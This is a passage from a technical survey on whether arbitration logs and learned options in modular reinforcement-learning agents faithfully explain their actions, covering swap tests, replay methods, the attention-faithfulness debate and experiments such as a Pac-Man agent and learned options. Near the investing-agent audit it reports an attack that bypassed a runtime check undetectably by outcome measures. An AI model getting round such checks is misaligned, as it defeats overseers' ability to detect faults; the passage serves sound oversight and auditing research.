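proposal of module i: pᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ)

arbiter's choice: m = g(z)

action: a = h(p_m, u)

Here xᵢ is the input to module i, z is the input to the arbiter, and u is the random draw. The swap test overwrites m, recomputes a, and leaves everything else unchanged. A log supports this calculation exactly if the modules are fixed functions of recorded inputs, the arbiter affects the action only through m, nothing unrecorded carries information between the parts, and the log includes u or some way to reproduce it.

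Modules that keep learning while the agent works violate the requirement that they be fixed, so an investigator needs their saved weights from step 41. Joint training also causes a problem that saved weights don't solve. If the arbiter nearly always took over near lava during training, the goal module may have had almost no practice there. A replay will correctly show what the module would have done at step 41, but that action may be an arbitrary reaction to unfamiliar conditions and a poor guide to what the module learned to pursue.

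The arbiter may also share a *trunk* with the modules, meaning a set of early layers whose output they all use. The computation behind the arbiter's choice then also affects the action through the chosen module. If the trunk has already computed something like "turn left", every module may propose going left. Swapping modules will show that the choice made no difference, but it won't show what determined the action. Parts that are always active, such as the shared experts in some language models, cause a similar problem.

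In tool-using agents the second route is easy to see, because the orchestrator both picks a worker and writes its instruction. If a replay sends the calculator an instruction meant for a search engine, the calculator will probably fail, but that isn't evidence that the search engine was the better choice. Rewriting the instruction to suit the calculator avoids this problem, though the replay then changes both the worker and the instruction.

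Hidden memory violates the remaining condition, because a replay that restores only the visible inputs starts the agent with the wrong memory. For example, a goal module might keep a trace of an earlier attempt at the left-hand corridor, and the agent that chose between work and play needed a weight that shrank each day.

Investigators can check for some of these failures before they change anything. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a method for agents in deterministic environments that re-executes every recorded action and verifies that each observation matches the original byte for byte. Only then does it replace one action and let the agent continue several times. Its score is a difference:

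score = success rate after the replacement − success rate after replaying the original action

The subtraction is needed because an agent that failed once might succeed on a second attempt by luck. If 7 of 10 continuations succeed after the replacement and 4 of 10 succeed after the original action (invented numbers), the replacement's estimated effect is 0.3, not 0.7. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) likewise treats resampling the same decision from the unchanged model as a "null intervention", and estimates a range of outcomes rather than a single alternative history. The physics simulator in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison because it can save its complete physical state and restore it into separate branches. Their pasts are bit-identical, and they differ only in the researcher's change.

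Outside such simulators, replay is rarely exact. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) reports a test in which some replayed steps received outputs resampled from earlier reruns. Performance fell gradually, and averaging two counterfactual samples recovered 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points compared with using one. But averaging generally can't remove a systematic shift, such as one caused by a website changing after the original run. A replay's accuracy is also often unclear. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) notes that *Causal Agent Replay* was validated only on two synthetic causal models, with no figure for how often a restored agent repeats the original action.

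### Four ways a true entry can mislead

In a hypothetical run of 100 steps, the log correctly records which module ran each time. The two modules propose the same action on 70 steps, so at most 30 entries can record a choice that changed the immediate action. A filter after the arbiter also replaces every move with "stay" while a door is closing.

| | Goal module ran | Rule module ran | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
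| All steps | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Modules proposed the same action | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Proposals differed, but the filter replaces either one | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Choice changed the immediate action | 8 | 14 | 22 |

In the swap test, choosing the rule module changed the action 14 times, while choosing the goal module changed it 8 times. Someone who only counted log entries would conclude that the goal module had more influence on the run, because it was chosen at 60 steps and the rule module at 40.

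*The modules agreed.* On the 70 steps where the proposals match, the choice of module made no difference to the immediate action, though it might matter later if the winner keeps control for several steps, as an option does. The module that ran can still be at fault. Mueller uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so neither passes the test by itself. If both modules propose walking into lava, a developer who repairs only the one logged as the winner can expect another accident when the arbiter picks the other. Mueller proposes intervening on combinations of parts as well as single ones. If the log includes every module's proposal, the developer can see such agreement without a replay.

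*A later part would have masked the change.* On 8 steps the modules disagreed, but the agent would have stayed put either way. Here too the choice had no effect on the action, but it may affect it on other steps, because the filter acts only while the door is closing. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, records a component replacement with no visible effect as "unresolved" if a later part could have masked the effect.

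Later events can also cancel a change that did get through. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survived because of ducking and ducked because of the boulder, but did not survive because of the boulder. An investigator who works backwards from an accident one step at a time can therefore blame a choice that made no difference to whether it happened. Suppose the choice at step 12 changed where the agent was at step 20, and its position at step 20 led to the accident. The accident might still have happened under the other choice at step 12, in a different way. To find out, the investigator has to replay everything from step 12 with the other choice.

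*The module does not do what its label says.* Suppose a programmer mixed up two codes, and the rule module blocks movement into water instead of lava. Its entries can still pass the swap test, because the module does change what the agent does. The mistake is in the label "rule", or in what a reader takes the rule to be. To check a label, a tester has to vary the module's inputs, for example by adding and removing lava while keeping everything else the same. Joshi and colleagues give a parallel from language models. If changing a layer's internal values makes a model refuse a request, researchers have shown only that a change there affects refusals under the tested conditions, not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism.

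*The entry records the arbiter's choice but not the reason for it.* The swap test can't show the reason either, because it overwrites m and bypasses g, the function that produced m. To tell whether the arbiter responds to the lava or to the red wall beside it, a tester has to remove the lava, leave the wall and see whether the arbiter still picks the rule module.

### Faithfulness and the dispute over attention

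Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on a prediction about reoffending. They also argue that human judgement can't measure faithfulness, since people who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other. This matters for arbitration logs because people may trust a record just because it comes straight from the agent's own parts.

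Attention weights are a useful precedent. In the text classifiers under debate, a network computes a hidden state for each word, gives each word a weight, and bases its prediction on the weighted sum of the hidden states. Many people read the weights as a record of which words mattered. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) gives the example of a negative film review where the weights emphasised "waste". Other weights that emphasised "was" left the prediction essentially unchanged at 0.01, and randomly shuffling the weights moved the output by a median of only 0.006.

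The weights were more informative in simpler networks. On film reviews, their correlation with a gradient-based measure of each word's importance was about 0.37 in recurrent networks and 0.65 in networks that processed each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because a recurrent network's hidden state for one word can contain information about all the others. A module that reads from a shared trunk has the same problem, because its name may suggest a narrow job even though its input already mixes everything.

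Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that the part of the network that produces the attention weights was trained together with the rest, so inserting different weights breaks the link being tested. They instead trained complete networks to make similar predictions with different weights. These weights were less extreme than the inserted ones and usually less useful than the originals. On film reviews, a simpler model guided by the original weights scored 0.905 out of 1, compared with 0.700 for the alternative weights. They also argue that weights can provide *an* explanation without being the only possible one.

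They also found that some of the data sets could not settle the argument. On one set of news articles, a network scored 0.960 with equal weights for every word and 0.964 with learned weights. The choice of weights made almost no difference, so changing them revealed little, just as changing the choice between modules reveals little when the modules agree. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) reached a conclusion between the two positions, that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

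Logs from command arbitration have one advantage over attention weights, because the agent carries out one module's proposal and discards the rest, whereas ordinary attention blends every word. Jain and Wallace thought attention that selects only a few inputs might be more transparent for this reason. The advantage shrinks when modules share a trunk, and mixture-of-experts routers lack it because they blend several experts. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, found that routing statistics did not predict the effect of removing an expert, and compared treating these statistics as causal to making the same mistake with attention weights.

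Overstatement is common in interpretability research. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could interpret about half of the claims as stronger than the evidence supported. They attributed this partly to unsettled terminology.

Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, because a determined critic can nearly always find some case where it fails. Swap tests on a sample of a log's entries could measure its faithfulness separately for different situations. In the invented run, the choice of module changed the action on 22% of the steps overall. The figure would probably be much higher near lava, where the modules tend to disagree, and close to zero in open corridors.

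## Experiments on agents with separately trained modules

Few researchers who build agents from separate modules have run anything like a swap test, though they often say that the arbiter's choices make the agent transparent. Their experiments mostly measure how well the agent performs. But several researchers changed a module, an arbiter or an input and reported what happened, which provides some evidence about how useful a log would be.

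### The Pac-Man agent

Noothigattu and colleagues made an early and clear case for transparency in 2018. Their agent plays Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. Two capsules make the ghosts "scared" for 40 frames, during which Pac-Man can eat them for extra points. The researchers wanted an agent that scores well without eating ghosts and that learns this ban from examples instead of a written rule.

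The researchers generated the examples artificially by training a policy with an added penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, making 3% of its moves random to imitate human error, and recording 100 demonstrations. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour, to give a weight to each of four events. They trained a *constraint policy* on those weights and a *reward policy* on the game's ordinary points. To check the method, they also applied it to demonstrations from the reward policy.

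| Event | Points in the game | Weight learned from play that avoids eating ghosts | Weight learned from ordinary play |
|---|---|---|---|
| eating a dot | 10 | 2.84 | 2.44 |
| winning | 500 | 55.07 | 138.80 |
| eating a ghost | 200 | −970.59 | 282.49 |
| losing | −500 | −234.34 | −949.17 |

(The learned weights are in thousandths. Only their relative sizes matter.)

Across 100 games, the reward policy averaged 1675.86 points, against an upper limit of 2170. The constraint policy averaged 1268.52 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. The upper limit without eating ghosts is 1370.

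The arbiter, or "orchestrator", is a *contextual bandit*, a simple learner that reads a few features of the situation, picks an option and receives a reward for that pick. It reads only a constant 1 and the distance d to the nearest scared ghost. For each policy k it learns two weights, which give an estimate of how well things will go if that policy acts:

estimate for policy k = μₖ₀ + μₖ₁ d

While learning, it draws the weights at random from a distribution that narrows as evidence accumulates, and it picks the policy with the higher estimate. The reward it learns from mixes the two objectives:

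λ (r_C + γ V_C(s′)) + (1 − λ) (r_R + γ V_R(s′))

Here r_C is the reward under the constraint weights, r_R is the reward in game points, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. V_C and V_R are the values of the next state under the two policies, and each assumes that its policy will stay in control from then on. The illusion of control therefore affects the arbiter's training, even though the arbiter never adds up the modules' Q-values to choose a move.

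Noothigattu and colleagues trained the orchestrator for 100 games at each value of λ. The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below and almost none when λ was above 0.22. At moderate values, the agent settled into using the reward policy until Pac-Man ate a capsule, the constraint policy while any ghost was scared, and then the reward policy again.

The researchers conclude that they know "exactly which policy is being played" and, because this orchestrator is interpretable, why each was chosen. Much of this holds up. Only d varies in the arbiter's input, so a red wall cannot have caused a switch. Once the weights are fixed, the two estimates are straight lines that cross at most once, so the arbiter amounts to a single threshold distance. Anyone with the four weights could check every switch in the log.

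But the log can't show whether the ban on eating ghosts changed the agent's move at any particular step. The constraint policy also earns reward for eating dots and winning, and by itself it reached 93% of the highest score possible without eating ghosts. Suppose the only scared ghost is on the far side of the maze and there is a dot just ahead. Both policies may well eat the dot. The entry "constraint policy" would be true, but the reward policy would have made the same move. Noothigattu and colleagues report no swap test, so readers can't tell how often the choice of the constraint policy changed the action. The test would be easy to run, since both policies are fixed and a tester could compare their moves whenever a ghost is scared.

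The experiment with λ helps a little because it is an intervention. Changing λ and retraining the orchestrator shows that the orchestrator's choices largely determine whether the agent eats ghosts over a whole game, but it doesn't show which steps mattered.

The record of switches also omits the value of λ. Changing λ by 0.005 is enough to turn an agent that eats many ghosts into one that eats almost none. Someone investigating why the agent ate a ghost would need to know the value of λ and who set it at least as much as which policy was in control.

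The last column of the table gives another reason not to treat a learned module's weights as its motives. In the game, eating a ghost is worth less than half as much as winning, but the weights learned from ordinary play make it worth about twice as much as winning. The researchers still consider the two sets of weights almost equivalent in the best policies they lead to. So the method can reproduce behaviour fairly well while reversing the relative importance of two goals.

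In *Online Matching via Reinforcement Learning*, Mignacco, Jonckheere and Stoltz (2025) make a similar claim for a far more consequential task, matching organ donors with recipients. Their modules are fixed policies that people can understand, and the arbiter learns how much weight to give each one in each situation. In the simplest version, the arbiter keeps these weights in a table. A module's weight in a given state depends on a running total of how much better or worse it has appeared to be there than the current mixture of modules, so a reader could trace why it has that weight. For large problems, a neural network replaces the table. People can still understand the modules, but the reasons for choosing between them may be about as hard to extract as the reasons for a single model's decisions.

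### Changing one module or one need

Developers will eventually replace a module, and old log entries are more useful if they still mean the same thing afterward. Simpkins and Isbell tested one such change on the rabbit agent. The food module earned 1 for eating and −0.1 on every other step. The wolf module earned −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 on every other step. In Arbi-Q, their command-arbitration agent, the arbiter and both modules update their Q-values after every action, each from its own reward.

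The researchers then multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten. They paused learning at regular intervals and scored each agent by the arbiter's own reward, averaged per step over 1,000 test episodes. The additive agent settled at a lower score than it had reached with comparable rewards. Arbi-Q's score didn't drop, and it performed equally well whether its modules learned by Sarsa or by Q-learning.

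An entry reading "wolf module" in Arbi-Q's log can therefore keep its meaning when a developer installs a version of that module with a different reward scale. The figures in an additive log would change with the scale.

The comparison favours Arbi-Q in one respect, because its arbiter learns from the test score, which the additive agent never receives. With comparable reward scales, though, the two agents reached similar scores, so the advantage can't have been large. Simpkins and Isbell say that the arbiter learns to use the wolf module when the wolf is close and the food module when it is far away, but their results are learning curves, which can't confirm this. Counting the arbiter's choices at each distance would be a better test, and a log would be enough for that.

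Dulberg and colleagues made a cruder change by altering one of the agent's bodily needs. Their agent had to keep four internal levels near a target of 5, while each level fell by 0.004 per step. The four resources were concentrated in different corners of a grid, so while the agent replenished one level, the others fell. The modular agent added the Q-values of four small networks, which together had about as many parameters as the single network of the agent it was compared with. Every network received the full input, including all four levels. The researchers chose the discount factor that best suited the single network, which if anything put the modular agent at a disadvantage.

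The modular agent needed almost no deliberate exploration. It made only 1% of its moves at random from nearly the start, yet did as well as or better than the best single agents, which benefited from a long initial period of more random behaviour. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module learns about places it wouldn't have chosen because the other modules lead the agent there.

Halfway through training, they fixed the fourth level at 20, far outside anything the networks had encountered. The single agents lost control of the other three levels and didn't clearly recover, while the modular agents kept them stable. This looks like what an overseer would want, because a fault in one need didn't spread to the rest. But the reward formulas may explain part of it. If dᵢ is the distance of level i from its target, then

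single agent's reward = the fall in √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

module i's reward = the fall in dᵢ²

Suppose all four levels are 1 away from their targets and the agent brings the first to within 0.9. The single agent earns a reward of about 0.088. If the fourth level is stuck 15 away from its target, the same improvement earns about 0.0008, over a hundred times less. The first module earns 0.19 in both cases. With one level that far off, the single agent had almost no reward for looking after its other needs, no matter how capable its network was. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a single network on the sum of the four modules' rewards.

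*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) reports similar advantages in a wider range of environments and as the number of needs grows. It attributes the modular agents' robustness to their exploration and their more efficient representation of the problem.

### Bids as a record of urgency

Some agents have no separately trained arbiter, and the modules bid for control instead. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) uses the example of a robot that feeds cats in a shelter. Each cat has its own policy, which proposes a move and a bid. The highest bidder controls the robot for the next few steps, with ties broken at random. To discourage exaggerated bids, the method penalizes either the winner ("Winner-Pays") or every policy ("All-Pay") in proportion to its bid. According to Shabadi and Mallik, an observer can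 tell which objective the agent is pursuing by seeing which policy is in control.

In simulation, the All-Pay robot scored 72.52, where the score is requests completed minus requests expired. The best single-policy version scored 51.78, about the same as Winner-Pays at 49.44.

The Atari game Assault shows why a log should include the bids. Shabadi and Mallik gave each enemy ship its own policy, and the Winner-Pays agent scored 556, compared with 359 for a single policy. However, most of the bids were 0, so the choice of winner was close to random. Shabadi and Mallik suggest that the improvement may come mainly from splitting up the objectives and little from learned urgency. A log entry such as "policy for ship 2" would correctly identify the policy in control, but a list of winners would not show that the choice was usually random.

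Even when bids vary, they can be hard to interpret. In Shabadi and Mallik's analysis, a policy's bid depends on its *control gain*, the value it expects if it wins control minus the value it expects if it loses. If all the hungry cats are in the same corner, every gain is small, because the robot will go there whichever policy wins. A policy may therefore bid low even when its cat urgently needs food, because the cat is about to be fed anyway.

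All-Pay bids are also partly random. Shabadi and Mallik consider a round with at least three policies in which one has the largest gain, G₁, another has the next largest, G₂, and the rest have less. They prove that the only equilibrium has the policies randomising their bids, and that the policy with the largest gain wins with probability

1 − G₂ / (2 G₁)

Under All-Pay, when two policies stand to gain 10 and 8, the more urgent one wins only 60% of the time. Under Winner-Pays, the most urgent policy always wins in any equilibrium with fixed bids, provided that its lead and the maximum bid are large enough. In theory, a Winner-Pays log is therefore better evidence of urgency, but in the cat shelter the robot performed better under All-Pay.

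The cats' policies aren't independent either, because they share one network and differ only in their inputs. The robot can serve a new cat by running another copy of the network, and Shabadi and Mallik tested it with up to 14 cats after training it with eight. But a developer can't correct the policy for one cat without changing them all. In a version where the robot has a battery, the designers also added a boost to the charging policy's bid that depends on the battery level. If a log recorded only the final bid, a reader could mistake the designers' rule for something the policy had learned.

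### Clean logs and good arbiters

Choosing one module at a time produces the cleanest log, but it can badly hurt performance. Wolf and Musolesi gave an agent a set of rules, a skill for unlocking doors, a database of past episodes and a "dynamic" module that learns during the task. Their selector either picks one module at each step or blends the modules' action probabilities. On an 8-by-8 grid where the agent has to pick up a key and open a door, blending earned an average reward of 0.94. Picking one module earned 0.02, compared with 0.01 for a single learner without the extra knowledge. On an empty 16-by-16 grid, all of these agents earned 0.93.

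Picking one module also made the agent more fragile. When Wolf and Musolesi added five modules that propose random moves, the reward of the agent that picks one module fell from 0.86 to 0.01 on a lava-crossing task, while the blended agent's reward stayed at 0.90.

For the blended agent, the log consists of weights. In the key-and-door task, the weights shift from the unlocking skill to the dynamic module once the agent has opened the door, at about its 11th action. Wolf and Musolesi regard this as the expected order and say that analysing the selector's outputs gives enough insight if the modules are interpretable. The dynamic module, however, is an ordinary network trained on the overall reward and is not interpretable. When it has a large weight, the reader mostly learns from the log that something like a single model is controlling the agent.

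A bad arbiter can also keep a perfect log. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained eight agents separately on Acrobot, a task in which a two-jointed arm must swing itself up. Liu turned each agent's recorded behaviour into rules of the form "in this kind of state, take this action". The arbiter follows the matching rule with the highest *confidence*, which is the share of times the source agent took that action in that kind of state. Confidence measures how consistent the agent was, regardless of whether the action worked. The log records the rule, the agent it came from and whether other rules conflicted with it.

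Each log entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint that depends on the previous entry, which makes later edits detectable. A checker re-executed the recorded steps and got exactly the same results. When Liu changed one reward in a copy of a log from another task, the checker rejected the copy at the first entry.

The arbiter, however, did worse than chance. It averaged −443.37, on a scale where −500 means complete failure, while a random choice among the matching rules averaged −187.02. The rules disagreed on 89.2% of steps, which was a warning sign in the log, but Liu had to replace the arbiter with a random chooser to find out that the arbiter was choosing badly.

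Liu traced the problem to a mismatch between training and testing. The rules came from training, when the agents chose actions partly at random, but in the tests they always took their preferred action. After Liu rebuilt the rules from preferred actions, the same arbiter averaged −141.77, against −234.26 for random choice. The rules still conflicted on 87.6% of steps and covered almost the same share of situations as before. Anyone monitoring only those two figures would have had little reason to think the agent had changed.

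Similar rules don't guarantee similar behaviour, either. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, two of Liu's agents had rules that agreed for all 77 kinds of state they had in common. On 10,000 new states, the agents themselves chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, about the level of chance with two actions. The rules may be too coarse, since they divide each measurement into just four ranges. Still, someone who used them to predict the effect of replacing one agent with the other would have been wrong about half the time.

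### Replacing parts with perfect versions

Replacing part of an agent with a random substitute shows whether the original does better than chance, while a perfect substitute shows how much the original's mistakes reduce performance. Alzahrani used perfect substitutes in an October 2026 audit of an agent that invests in a simulated market, which moves between bull, stagnation and crisis regimes. The simulator records the true regime, but the agent has to infer it.

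The agent's parts work in sequence:

1. A detector estimates the current regime.
2. A controller chooses settings such as the level of risk.
3. A generator produces 512 scenarios for the next period's returns.
4. A runtime check accepts or rejects the scenarios.
5. An allocator chooses the portfolio.

Developers can log what each part of these agents produced, even though no arbiter chooses between rival modules. Like arbitration logs, these logs raise the question of whether a given entry affected the result. Alzahrani measured results with the Sharpe ratio, which is average return divided by volatility.

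Giving the generator the true regime instead of the detector's estimate changed the ratio by +0.041 ± 0.153, which is indistinguishable from no change. The detector was still poor, and the share of crises it recognised fell from 54% to 7% as extreme returns became more common. Its mistakes had little visible effect because the generator discarded most of the signal. Even with the true regime, the generator reproduced only 29% of the difference in average returns between bull markets and crises. When Alzahrani bypassed it and gave the allocator scenarios from clean historical data for the correct regime, the ratio rose by 0.68.

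The bypass shows that the generator is a bottleneck, but it doesn't rule out problems with the detector. A better detector might help once the generator works properly, and Alzahrani did not test the combinations of detector and generator that would show whether it would.

To keep such conclusions separate, the audit records each claim with its evidence, its scope and one of four verdicts. *Supported* means the evidence backs the claim within that scope. *Unsupported* means the evidence conflicts with the claim, or a condition needed to interpret the evidence isn't met. *Unresolved* means the experiment can't distinguish between the explanations, and *not evaluated* means nobody ran an experiment to test the claim.

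| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The generator is a bottleneck | bypassing it raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.68 | supported, for this trained generator |
| Better regime detection would not help | the true regime made no detectable difference, but the generator could be hiding a benefit | unresolved |
| The runtime check certifies good decisions | its score doesn't measure the risk it is supposed to limit | unsupported |
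| The agent would contain an attack on its trusted validator | Alzahrani specified this attack but did not run it | not evaluated |

By this standard, the claim that the Pac-Man agent left a particular ghost alone because the constraint policy was in control is "not evaluated".

The size of an effect also depends on which actions the test allows. Alzahrani compared investors who knew the true regime with the best fixed portfolio. When the investors could only switch between two standard portfolios, knowing the regime was worth 0.07 ± 0.08. When they could use a different portfolio for each regime, it was worth 0.28 ± 0.08. A swap test has the same limitation. If the only other module available proposes much the same moves as the one that ran, the arbiter's choice will appear to have hardly mattered, even if a third module would have done far better.

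Fixing a visible fault may not help much either. Alzahrani repaired a version of the generator that reproduced 47% of the difference between regimes. The repaired version overshot, reproducing 186%, though the predicted shift was now in nearly the right direction. The Sharpe ratio changed by only 0.075 ± 0.174. In a separate experiment, correcting the average returns alone added 0.020 ± 0.206, correcting the scenarios alone added 0.079 ± 0.066, and correcting both added 0.221 ± 0.160. This suggests that some faults have to be repaired together, but the audit's six runs are too few to determine the size of the combined effect.

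Alzahrani also attacked the agent by bypassing its runtime check. The portfolios still met their constraints, the allocator's records were intact, and the maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) was 9.9%, the lowest in the comparison. An overseer could not have detected the bypass from any outcome measure, so the log has to record whether the check ran. It should also record failed attempts, because the agent regenerates rejected scenarios up to three times, and a set that passes on the last attempt is weaker evidence than one that passes on the first.

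## Experiments on learned options and hierarchical agents

The designers of the Pac-Man agent and the cat-feeding robot decided what each module was for. An agent that learns its own options starts with a fixed number of untrained ones, and training determines what each one does. A log entry such as "option 3" means nothing to a reader until somebody has studied what that option does, and studying it sometimes reveals little.

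### How an agent learns its own options

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced a method that much later work builds on. The designer specifies only the number of options. The agent learns each option's sub-policy and stopping rule, and the upper-level policy that picks among the options, from the task reward alone. Training adjusts every sub-policy to increase the whole agent's reward, so no option has its own objective unless the designer adds extra rewards.

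Training adjusts the stopping rule by comparing two values. Let Q(s, o) be the value of continuing with option o in state s, and let V(s) be the expected value if the upper level chooses again:

advantage of continuing = Q(s, o) − V(s)

Training makes the option more likely to stop in a state where the advantage is negative. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) explains that training makes the option last longer when the advantage is positive.

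Suppose option A is worth 5.00 in some state and option B is worth 4.95 (invented numbers), and the upper level always picks the better one. V(s) is then 5.00, so the advantage is −0.05 for B and 0 for A. Training makes B more likely to stop but never makes A more likely to continue. Because the estimates are noisy, A will sometimes look worse than B, and training will then make A more likely to stop as well.

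Bacon and colleagues found that options tend to get shorter during training. They had expected this, because single actions are enough to solve any task of this kind. To counter it, they added 0.01 to the current option's advantage, which makes that advantage positive. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes a similar margin, the "deliberation cost", as how much better another option must be before it replaces the current one. The length of a log entry therefore depends partly on a margin that a programmer chose, and an option that ran for 40 steps might have run for five with a smaller one.

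Some of the options Bacon and colleagues obtained were easy to describe. In a grid of four rooms, options were more likely to stop near the doorways, although the agent hadn't been told that doorways mattered. In the submarine game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one for sequences that included moving up and the other for sequences that included moving down. A log of that agent would be readable, but an overseer still couldn't tell why the submarine was moving up, such as whether it was attacking something or getting away from it.

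In the Atari agents, the sub-policies, stopping rules and upper-level policy also shared their early network layers. A log of option names would therefore omit what those layers computed.

### Accurate logs with nothing in them

Kamat and Precup (2020), in *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic*, list several ways in which a set of learned options can collapse. One option may learn the whole task, options may shrink to single actions, or several options may become nearly identical. A log of 1,000 steps would be correct in every case:

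| Collapse | What the log would contain | What a swap test would probably find |
|---|---|---|
| One option does everything | the same option throughout | the action often changes, because the other options had little practice |
| Options last one step | up to 1,000 separate choices | the action often changes, but the entry adds little to the action itself |
| Options become copies | a varied list of options | the action rarely changes |

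The first row shows that a log can pass a swap test and still be uninformative. If option 1 always runs, replacing it with an untrained option may well make the agent fall over. The choice of option 1 caused the action, but the overseer learns only that the agent used the part that works. When options last a single step, the upper level is in effect choosing single actions, and the reasons for its choices are as hard to extract as a single model's.

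Kamat and Precup blame the stopping rule for much of one option's dominance. An option that looks slightly worse stops early, gets less practice and so stays worse. Shazeer and colleagues saw a similar feedback loop in their router. In Kamat and Precup's tests on simulated robots, only one of option-critic's two options remained relevant to the task.

In *Discovering Hierarchies Using Imitation Learning from Hierarchy Aware Policies*, Deshpande, Harshavardhan and Ravindran (2018) found very short options when they analysed a different method, Deep Discovery of Options (Fox et al., 2017). This method infers options from recordings of an expert's actions. In a four-room grid, four of the six options had an average probability between 0.64 and 0.81 of stopping at each step. An option with a constant stopping probability of 0.64 lasts about 1.6 steps on average. The agent learned faster without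 the options than with them.

The results were not much better in two Atari games. Deshpande and colleagues gave the agent 10 options for Pong and 20 for Krull, but at most three in each game looked useful. The rest mostly produced rapid back-and-forth movements.

### Useful options without a fixed meaning

Options that avoid collapse can still be hard to label. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, published in April 2026 but finished in 2021) examines how agents used a set of four options. The agents had to make a hammer on a four-by-four grid by collecting wood and stone and turning them into a handle and a head. The researchers learned the options once from demonstrations, then repeatedly trained new agents to use them.

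They selected 100 successful runs, each from a different agent, in which the agents collected and made things in the same order: stone, head, wood, handle, hammer. They then counted how many agents were using each option at each time step.

| Option | Where the runs used it |
|---|---|
| 4 | at the start, in nearly 60 of the 100 runs |
| 1 and 2 | next, with each apparently suited to one of two equally short routes |
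| 3 | towards the end, when agents also often chose single actions |

Vereecken and colleagues concluded that the options had specialised, since an even mixture at every step would have suggested general-purpose options. This is fairly good evidence that a description of an option can carry over between agents that use the same frozen set. It is weaker than it looks because the researchers compared only runs with the same order of events and ran no swap tests.

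When Vereecken and colleagues relearned the options with different random seeds, they got quite different options. The most common order of events also changed, though it was still optimal. They attribute this to option discovery being *under-constrained*, meaning that many sets of options fit the same demonstrations equally well. Some of this freedom is deliberate, because they limited how closely options could fit particular demonstrations to keep the options reusable.

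A developer who retrains the options therefore has to work out their meanings again. "Option 4" may do something unrelated after retraining, even if the agent still makes hammers equally well. An overseer who compared logs from before and after retraining could mistake a change of numbering for a change of strategy, or miss a real change because the counts looked similar.

Deshpande and colleagues hand-coded options for an expert, recorded the expert's actions and used the same method to infer the options. The resulting model imitated the expert well. Its average squared shortfall in value, compared with the expert, was 0.014, against 0.198 to 0.468 in their earlier grids. But the inferred options did not much resemble the hand-coded ones. The comparison was visual and covered small grids, so it can't establish how often this happens, though it does show that a model can match an agent's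 behaviour closely while dividing it into the wrong parts. This is a problem for reconstructing a missing log from recorded actions.

Options that are useful for planning aren't necessarily readable either. Young and Sutton (2023), in *Iterative Option Discovery for Planning, by Planning*, trained sets of options so that, in each state, at least one would match the results of a search for the next several steps. In a simple task with a reward at one unknown edge of a grid, the four options came close to "go left", "go right", "go up" and "go down".

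A harder task put a maze behind a control panel. The agent had to walk to one of four buttons on a small grid, and every eighth step the software carried out the selected move in the maze. The five options the agent learned greatly improved the search. They behaved differently from one another, but Young and Sutton did not find them "particularly interpretable", even though learning one option per button would have been natural.

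This agent's search tests each possible action followed by each option, then uses the results to pick one action. The agent takes that action and searches again. A log entry naming the best option would therefore identify a simulated continuation that the agent might never follow.

### Making learned options easier to read

Rewarding differences between options addresses the problem of copies. Kamat and Precup trained agents on a mixed reward:

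(1 − τ) × task reward + τ × difference between the options' action probabilities

The designer chooses τ. A new stopping rule replaces the usual one and encourages options to stop where their behaviour differs more than usual. The upper level then tends to choose at points where its choice matters, so more entries should change the action in a swap test.

Both options stayed in use in the tests. In a T-shaped maze, options stopped in the corridor before the junction, and one option then went to the chosen goal. In another task, one option turned on the spot until the goal came into view and the other walked towards it. These behaviours would make good log entries. The options were less clear in a hopping robot, which used both just before landing to keep its balance, and neither had an obvious purpose of its own.

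The new agents outperformed option-critic by a wide margin but learned more slowly at first because they had to train both options. Adding options also increased the experience they needed. The weight of the diversity term also matters. When Deshpande and colleagues tried a similar term, options lasted a median of one step at a weight of 0.01, six steps at 0.5 and one step again at 0.7. They suggest that a low weight leaves the options too similar, while a high one makes them too different to be useful. The weight of 0.5 also gave the largest error in their comparison.

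A simpler approach is to limit switching directly. *Data-efficient Hindsight Off-policy Option Learning* (Wulfmeier, Rao and colleagues, 2021) capped the number of switches between options in a run. The cap made little difference to performance when agents learned everything from scratch, but improved it considerably when they reused trained options on a new task. A cap also shortens the log, but it can't ensure that an option has a purpose.

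Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested *information asymmetry*, which means hiding some information from the lower level. Simulated bodies had to reach one of three targets, and in one version only the upper level received information about the target. The researchers measured how evenly the agent used its options (entropy) and how clearly the options' actions formed separate groups (a score from −1 to 1).

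| Body | Entropy without hiding | Entropy with hiding | Separation without hiding | Separation with hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 1.80 | 2.23 | −0.30 | −0.13 |
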